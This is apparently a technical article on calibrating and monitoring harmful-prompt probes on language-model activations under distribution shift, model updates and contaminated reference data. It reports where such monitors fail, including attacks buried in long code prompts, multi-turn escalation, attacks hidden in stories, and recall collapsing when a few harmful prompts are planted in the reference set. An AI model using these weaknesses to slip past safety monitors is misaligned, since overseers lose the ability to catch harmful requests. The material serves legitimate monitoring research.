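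Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They shifted the distribution of two of these variables and aimed for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, unweighted intervals contained it 82.2% of the time. Weighting the intervals with the true weights raised this to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by logistic regression or random forests raised it to 91.0%. Random forests sometimes put the probability that an input was new at exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers clipped these probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

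Coverage varied more between splits for weighted intervals than for unweighted ones, a drawback that *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also notes. When the sample was reduced to the effective sample size, the coverage of unweighted intervals varied by almost the same amount as that of the weighted ones, so the effective sample size formula was a good guide to the variation here.

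The test was easy for logistic regression because the true log ratio was linear, and it used only five variables, while an activation has thousands. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid estimating the ratio in high dimensions. If the shift acts only through a simple variable, such as the language of a request, and the distribution of requests within each language stays the same, the ratio for the whole input equals the ratio for that variable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates weighting with two groups whose frequencies change. A developer who knows that only the mix of languages or customers has changed can therefore count requests instead of estimating a ratio on activations.

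The guarantee also assumes that the new inputs do not depend on the old data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers the case where they do, called feedback covariate shift. Attackers who reword their requests after each block create this kind of shift, because the threshold they are trying to evade was set using the calibration data. Correct weights would have to account for how the attackers respond.

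### Which shifts weights can absorb

After applying weights, a developer still needs to check that they work. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests this continuously, using the betting scheme behind e-processes. For each new labelled case, it computes a p-value, which is roughly the weighted share of old cases where the model's prediction was further from the true label than it was in the new case. If the weights are right and the relation between input and label is unchanged, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

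A gambler then bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. A bet on low values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if they are evenly spread. If new cases keep producing p-values around 0.05, each bet multiplies the stake by about 1.45, and the stake passes 100 times its starting value after 13 cases. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching that level to 1% when the p-values are evenly spread. *WATCH* splits the stake among bets on low values, bets on high values and no bet, because nobody knows in advance which way the scores will move.

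A running stake of this kind is called a martingale. *WATCH* also runs a second, unweighted martingale on the inputs alone, and it starts estimating weights when that martingale passes its own threshold. Comparing the two martingales also helps to diagnose the problem.

| Martingale on inputs alone | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | Weights have absorbed the shift; no alarm |
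| Rises | Raises an alarm | Inputs have moved too far for the weights |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | The relation between input and label has changed |

Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift in medical spending data, after which the prediction intervals still contained the true value often enough. An unweighted martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one adapted. They also tested small photographs, increasing both the brightness distortion and the share of photographs distorted. The weighted martingale stayed below its alarm threshold at the mild and middle settings and crossed it at the most severe.

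The weighted martingale also quickly detected changes in the relation between input and label. On the medical data it needed 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for a sequential test that tracked the intervals' error rate directly. The unweighted martingale was just as fast, so the advantage of the weights is that they prevent needless alarms.

An alarm can also mean that the ratio estimator is too simple. In a synthetic test, no straight boundary could separate old inputs from new ones. Weights from logistic regression failed, and the martingale raised an alarm. A neural network estimated usable weights from the same data and avoided the alarm. The alarm did not signal a loss of safety, because the intervals had become too cautious. A similar problem could arise if a service began to receive more very short and very long prompts and fewer of medium length, because a log ratio that is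 linear in length can't rise at both ends.

*WATCH* has three limitations for monitoring activations. The weighted martingale needs the true label of each new case, but a service rarely learns whether a request was harmful. The practical version also reuses one calibration set for all new cases, so its guarantee requires a set large enough to match the true distribution of scores. Finally, the tests used tabular data and small images, not language models.

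### An audit of recalibrated judges

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit in which weights did not help language models. The audit tested judges, language models that state a probability that another model's answer is correct. These probabilities are often badly calibrated, so a developer might fit a correction on one subject and apply it to others. The audit covered 13 judges, eight subjects (including mathematics, code and summarisation) and 1,176 transfers from one subject to another.

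The table covers the 448 main transfers. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant, so it has one parameter to fit, while Platt scaling has two. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

| Correction | Labels from the new subject | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | – |
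| Platt scaling | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on the new subject | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |

The weights came from a classifier that used the text of the questions to separate old subjects from new ones. It did so almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. Because no old question looked like the new ones, all the old questions received nearly the same weight, and weighted Platt scaling became ordinary Platt scaling. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A value that high is normally reassuring, but here it only reflected the nearly equal weights, so a developer should also check the classifier's AUROC.

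To check their implementation, Afrin and Shihab constructed a shift with enough overlap and a relation between score and correctness that Platt scaling could not represent. Estimated weights reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did, which confirmed that the implementation worked. When they changed the relation between score and correctness instead, neither estimated nor true weights helped. The failure on real subjects therefore suggests that the subjects did not overlap enough, at least in the words of the questions. Their activations might overlap more, but the audit did not try weights based on activations.

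Using a simpler correction helped much more than weighting. When fitted to only 24 labelled answers, a fifth of the Platt corrections gave nearly the same probability to every answer. Using sixteen labels from the new subject gave the best average result, but the improvement over temperature scaling without new labels was small compared with the uncertainty.

Without assumptions, correcting a monitor requires new labels. Suppose that all new answers look alike and receive the same score, and that either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method without new labels must output the same probability in both, and that probability is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

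### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

The gap between training and test inputs was larger for the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks in their training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens. In the long test prompts, a harmful request was buried in computer code, and similarly built harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the error rates of four probes and a prompted language model.

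| Test set | Linear, mean over tokens | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts too | Attention within short windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
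| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes the evidence of a harmful request. If 1,000 tokens of a harmful request score 5 and 899,000 tokens of code score −1, the mean is −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. The probe in the fifth column, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the score.

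A probe that scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token raises false alarms on long prompts rather than missing attacks, because more tokens mean more chances of a high score. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues did not try importance weights, but weights could not have closed this gap. If length is part of the input, the old data contain nothing near 900,000 tokens, so the density ratio has no finite value there. If the input is only the average activation, a long attack probably looks similar to harmless coding prompts. The same input then has a different label in the new data, which violates the other condition for weighting, that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

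The short windows probably work because they restore the overlap. Ten tokens from a long prompt can resemble ten tokens from a short one, even though the full prompts do not. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Neither fix helped much with the other shifts. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts innocently and escalates, and 42% of attacks hidden in a story. Gaps in the training data can't fully explain these misses, because the data did include multi-turn attacks.

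Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This approach can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because that case is never sent to Gemini.

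## What happens when the monitored model or the reference data change

Importance weights correct for a change in how often each input occurs, but not for an update to the monitored model, because the update changes the activation that the same prompt produces. The monitor still applies the ratio function it learned from the old model, and the information that function uses may now be in different coordinates.

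In the worked example, where benign activations follow N(0,1) and harmful ones N(2,1), suppose an update adds 0.5 to every activation. The true ratio for each prompt stays the same, since an invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect density ratios. But the log ratio as a function of the new activation x is 2x − 3, while the monitor still computes 2x − 2, so its ratios are all too high by a factor of e, about 2.7. The order of the prompts hasn't changed, so AUROC is still 0.92. At the old threshold of x = 2.33, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4% and recall from 37% to 57%.

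### A frozen threshold across 16 updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on public language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they froze the probe and threshold, replaced the model with a later version, and scored the same prompts again, so changes in traffic could not affect the result. They tested 14 updates on one dataset and two updates on two datasets, for 18 combinations of update and dataset. Each result is an average over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

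The first phase covered seven updates to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Six of these updates turn the base model into its chat version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells. The second phase covered nine updates, nearly all to models that had already had some chat training. In this phase, the rate at least doubled in two cells, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in six. The table shows four cells from each phase. The two phases use different test prompts here, so their recall levels aren't comparable.

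| Phase | Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
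| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| 2 | Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| 2 | Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B, last stage of chat training | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 is the average of the ratios from each split, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cells. In Evan Duan's benchmark, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, a usable probe is stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. None of the 18 probes was stale by this definition.

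In all ten cells where the false-positive rate doubled, recall also rose, so the harm was extra false alarms. The update from Mistral 7B chat v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect and halved recall. A drop in recall is more dangerous for a safety monitor than extra false alarms, and it is harder to notice because missed cases trigger no alarm.

The study can't establish that turning a base model into a chat model does more damage than later updates do, because the phases also differ in how the probe reads the prompt. In the first phase, the models received plain text and the probe averaged activations over all tokens. In the second, chat models received their usual chat formatting and the probe averaged over the user's message only. Two second-phase updates doubled the false-positive rate, and in both cases the formatting had changed along with the weights. When Shire and Kim repeated the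 second phase with probes that read only the last position, no rate doubled and three fell by more than half, including the rate for the Llama chat update, which had more than doubled under the original reading. They also selected the layer and the regularisation again for this variant, so the token position may not be the only cause of the difference.

### A shift in mean and spread

Most of the damage follows from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The two-moment model of Shire and Kim replaces each old benign score s with

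μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

and counts the share of the new values that reach the old threshold. For benign scores that start as N(0,1), with a threshold of 2.33, it gives these rates:

| Mean after the update | Standard deviation after the update | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.4% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02% |

In the fourth row, the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean and is now only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 above it. If harmful scores move by the same rule, AUROC doesn't change. The false-positive rate is sensitive because the threshold sits in the tail of the benign distribution, where a small change in the distribution changes the area above the threshold by a large factor.

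Shire and Kim registered their predictions for this two-moment model before they had any second-phase scores. The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of these were easy cases because the rate had barely moved. Among the 22 where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that accurate in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that used only the shift in the mean. The two moments come from the same benign prompts as the false-positive rate, so the model explains the change after the event and doesn't forecast it.

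When fine-tuning moves a model's activations, the direction of the movement matters more than its size. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 on either general instructions or safety data, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. At the probe's layer, general fine-tuning moved the average benign activation by 16 to 29 standard deviations in total across all 4,096 coordinates. Almost all of that movement was at right angles to the direction the probe measures. After 25 steps of general fine-tuning, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after fine-tuning on one of the safety datasets. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves the activations for benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, though they ran each kind of training only once.

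### Which check to run after an update

A developer who has kept the benign prompts used to set the threshold can rescore them with the updated model. Shire and Kim compared several ways to use those scores. Their estimated-rate check computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores before and after the update, assumes both sets are normally distributed, and raises a flag if the estimated false-positive rate has doubled or halved. A cruder check counts how many stored prompts now reach the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any change in distribution by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. The table covers 156 combinations of first-phase cell and layer. A combination is "damaged" if the false-positive rate on separate test prompts at least doubled or halved.

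| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Harmless cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test missed the fewest damaged cases but raised a false alarm on almost half of the harmless ones. With 1,000 scores from before the change and 1,000 from after, the test at its usual 5% significance level detects a gap of about 0.06 between the two score distributions. Moving benign scores up by 0.2 standard deviations produces a gap of 0.08 but raises the monitor's false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.7%. More data makes the test more sensitive to such harmless shifts. With 100,000 scores on each side, it detects a shift of about 0.015 standard deviations, which raises the false-positive rate only to 1.04%.

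A tripwire that stops a service whenever the distribution changes would therefore stop it after many harmless updates, just as novelty detectors flag harmless conversations in a new language. A density ratio between the old and new model's activations would be even more sensitive. If an update moves each of 4,096 independent coordinates by 0.1 standard deviations, a classifier separates the two versions almost perfectly, as in the earlier density chasm example. But a probe whose weights sum to zero would still give every prompt the same score. The change is worth investigating, but it does not show whether the monitor still works. An automatic response should depend on the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, or on recall where labelled harmful prompts exist.

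### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest fix is to recompute the threshold from the updated model's scores on the stored benign prompts. In the fourth row of the two-moment table, the new threshold would be 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.33 = 3.29. In all nine first-phase cells, recomputing the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This required running 1,000 prompts through the model once and no new labels.

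Those are averages over many splits. A single reset with 1,000 prompts still misses a 1% target by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, so a developer who has promised a limit needs the usual safety margin for a threshold set from a sample. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic, and the developer must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores don't apply to a new model.

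Resetting the threshold doesn't correct the estimated density ratio. At the new threshold of 3.29, the correct ratio is 14, the same as at the old threshold, but the stored log ratio, 2x − 2, gives a ratio of 98. A developer who uses the ratio to calculate a probability of harm has to recalibrate the ratio as well.

A reset does not always restore a monitor's recall after a model update. After the Mistral base-to-chat update and a reset, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. Monitors can also lose recall when someone optimises a model or a user's prompts against them. This loss may not be visible on benign prompts, so detecting it requires labelled harmful prompts that the developer keeps secret.

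Resetting the threshold from live traffic requires no stored prompts, but it can lower recall when harmful prompts become more common. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps a constant share of unlabelled traffic above the threshold. When they raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold as though the scores had shifted. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

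### When the ranking changes too

A new threshold can't help if the update has changed how the probe's scores rank the prompts. Duan tested linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, for four kinds of content and 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, left the ranking almost intact, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a fall that large in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least.

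Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, report similar losses of 8 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B to refuse harmful requests. When they instead described each activation by its similarity to the activations of fixed anchor prompts, the average loss stayed below 5 points. By contrast, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes from four base models to versions trained to imitate a stronger model, and AUROC on one test set changed by at most 1.1 points. Nobody has explained why some updates preserve a monitor's rankings and others don't. The studies used different models, prompts and training data. Duan's probes also read the last token, while those of Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens.

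Even when a model update worsens a probe's ranking, the new activations usually still contain the information the probe relied on. In Duan's tests, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining needs labels. Realignment instead runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 stale cases where Duan tried it, realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

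Realignment is less effective at correcting the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted the map either by regularised regression or as a rotation. In the first phase, the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells with the regression map and in six with the rotation. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore remeasure the false-positive rate.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reached a much more alarming conclusion by simulating model updates. They trained logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from the last-token activations of two small Qwen models, scaled to length 1. Then they added random noise to the test activations, rescaled them and applied the unchanged classifier. With noise of 0.01 the AUROC fell by less than 0.05, but with noise above 0.02 it fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, the level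 of chance. Monitoring the classifier's average confidence would not have revealed this drop, since it fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors.

This simulation changes the activations far more than Sahoo and colleagues state. They equate noise of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but their formula adds noise of that size to every coordinate. With about 900 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √900 = 0.6, which rotates an activation of length 1 by about 31°.

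The noise is also independent for each prompt, whereas a real update applies one function to all prompts, so similar prompts tend to move together. In the worked example, moving every activation by the same amount leaves AUROC at 0.92. Independent noise would need a standard deviation of 11, compared with 1 within each class, to lower it to 0.55. Sahoo and colleagues also tried a shift in one fixed direction and again reported near-chance results, which is hard to explain because such a shift should barely affect the order of the scores. They acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates. Duan's results are a better guide to the effects of real updates. Fine-tuning left about 14% of probes with an AUROC below 0.70, and quantization left none.

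### Outliers in the data behind the ratio

The stored data can also be wrong from the start, or become wrong as a developer adds to it. Even a few harmful prompts can raise the threshold too far. Shire and Kim put ten harmful prompts with very high scores into a reference set of 1,000 and reset the threshold to flag 1% of it. Those ten prompts made up the entire 1%, so the threshold rose above every benign score and recall fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Accidental contamination does less damage. If a random 1% of the stored prompts in the worked example were harmful, recall would fall from 37% to 32%.

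Fitting a ratio can be more fragile still, because a single point can outweigh all the others. Log-linear KLIEP, applied to one number, chooses the slope θ that maximises

θ × (mean of x over the target) − log(mean of e^(θx) over the reference).

The solution to the worked example is θ = 2. Suppose that one of the 1,000 reference samples is a corrupted value of 10. At θ = 2, this sample adds e²⁰/1,000, or about 485,000, to a mean that would otherwise be 7.4. The fit can reduce this only by lowering θ, which falls to about 0.54, and the estimated ratio at x = 3 drops from 55 to 3.6. An outlier in the target sample affects the fit through an ordinary average, so it has to be much larger to do comparable damage. The logistic loss is less sensitive to both kinds of outlier, as it is to mislabelled examples.

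Liu, Takeda and colleagues (2017), in *Trimmed Density Ratio Estimation*, remove outliers from the target sample during the fit. At each step, the method ranks the target samples by estimated ratio, ignores a chosen share with the highest ratios, and updates the coefficients using the rest. In one test, they drew 500 samples from each of two normal distributions and added one outlier, with a value of 10 in every coordinate, to the target. Ordinary log-linear KLIEP failed completely, while the trimmed version, set to ignore 10% of the target, did almost as well as the ordinary method did without the outlier.

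When density ratio estimation trims the samples with the highest ratios, the error in the coefficients provably shrinks roughly as √(log d / n), where d is the number of features and n is the size of the smaller clean sample. The proof requires a clean reference sample, a known share of outliers, and outliers whose true log ratios lie well above those of all the good points. These conditions suit a comparison of recent traffic with a trusted period better than a harm detector, where the target samples with the highest ratios are the clearest examples of harm and trimming would discard them.

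Nagumo and Fujisawa (2024), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Doubly Strong Robustness*, protect both samples. They multiply each example's contribution to the loss by a weight w(x) that falls towards zero far from ordinary data. The same weight applies to the target and the reference, so the true ratio still minimises the expected loss. In *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025), they prove that the error in the coefficients is at most a constant multiple of

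√(k log d / n) + √k · εν / (1 − ε_p).

Here k is the number of features that matter, ε_p is the fraction of outliers in the target sample, ε is the larger of the two samples' outlier fractions, and ν measures the largest influence that any outlier keeps after weighting. The second term is small if outliers are rare or have tiny weights, so the method can tolerate many distant outliers. The density ratio can be unbounded as long as its product with the weight is bounded.

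The weight is hard to choose. Their example, e raised to minus the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates, works well in a few dimensions. For an ordinary activation with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, that sum averages 12,288 with a standard deviation of about 630. The weights would differ so much that one activation would typically carry nearly all of the total weight. A developer would have to compress or rescale the activations first. Nobody seems to have tested either robust method on a language model.

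Neither trimming nor weighting helps much with harmful requests that sit unnoticed in trusted traffic, because these aren't outliers in the statistical sense. If a share ε of the reference sample follows the harmful distribution, even a perfect estimator learns

r(x) / [1 − ε + ε r(x)],

which is the relative ratio with α = ε, so the order of the activations survives. With 1% contamination, a true ratio of 55 becomes 36, and a true ratio of 800 million becomes 100.
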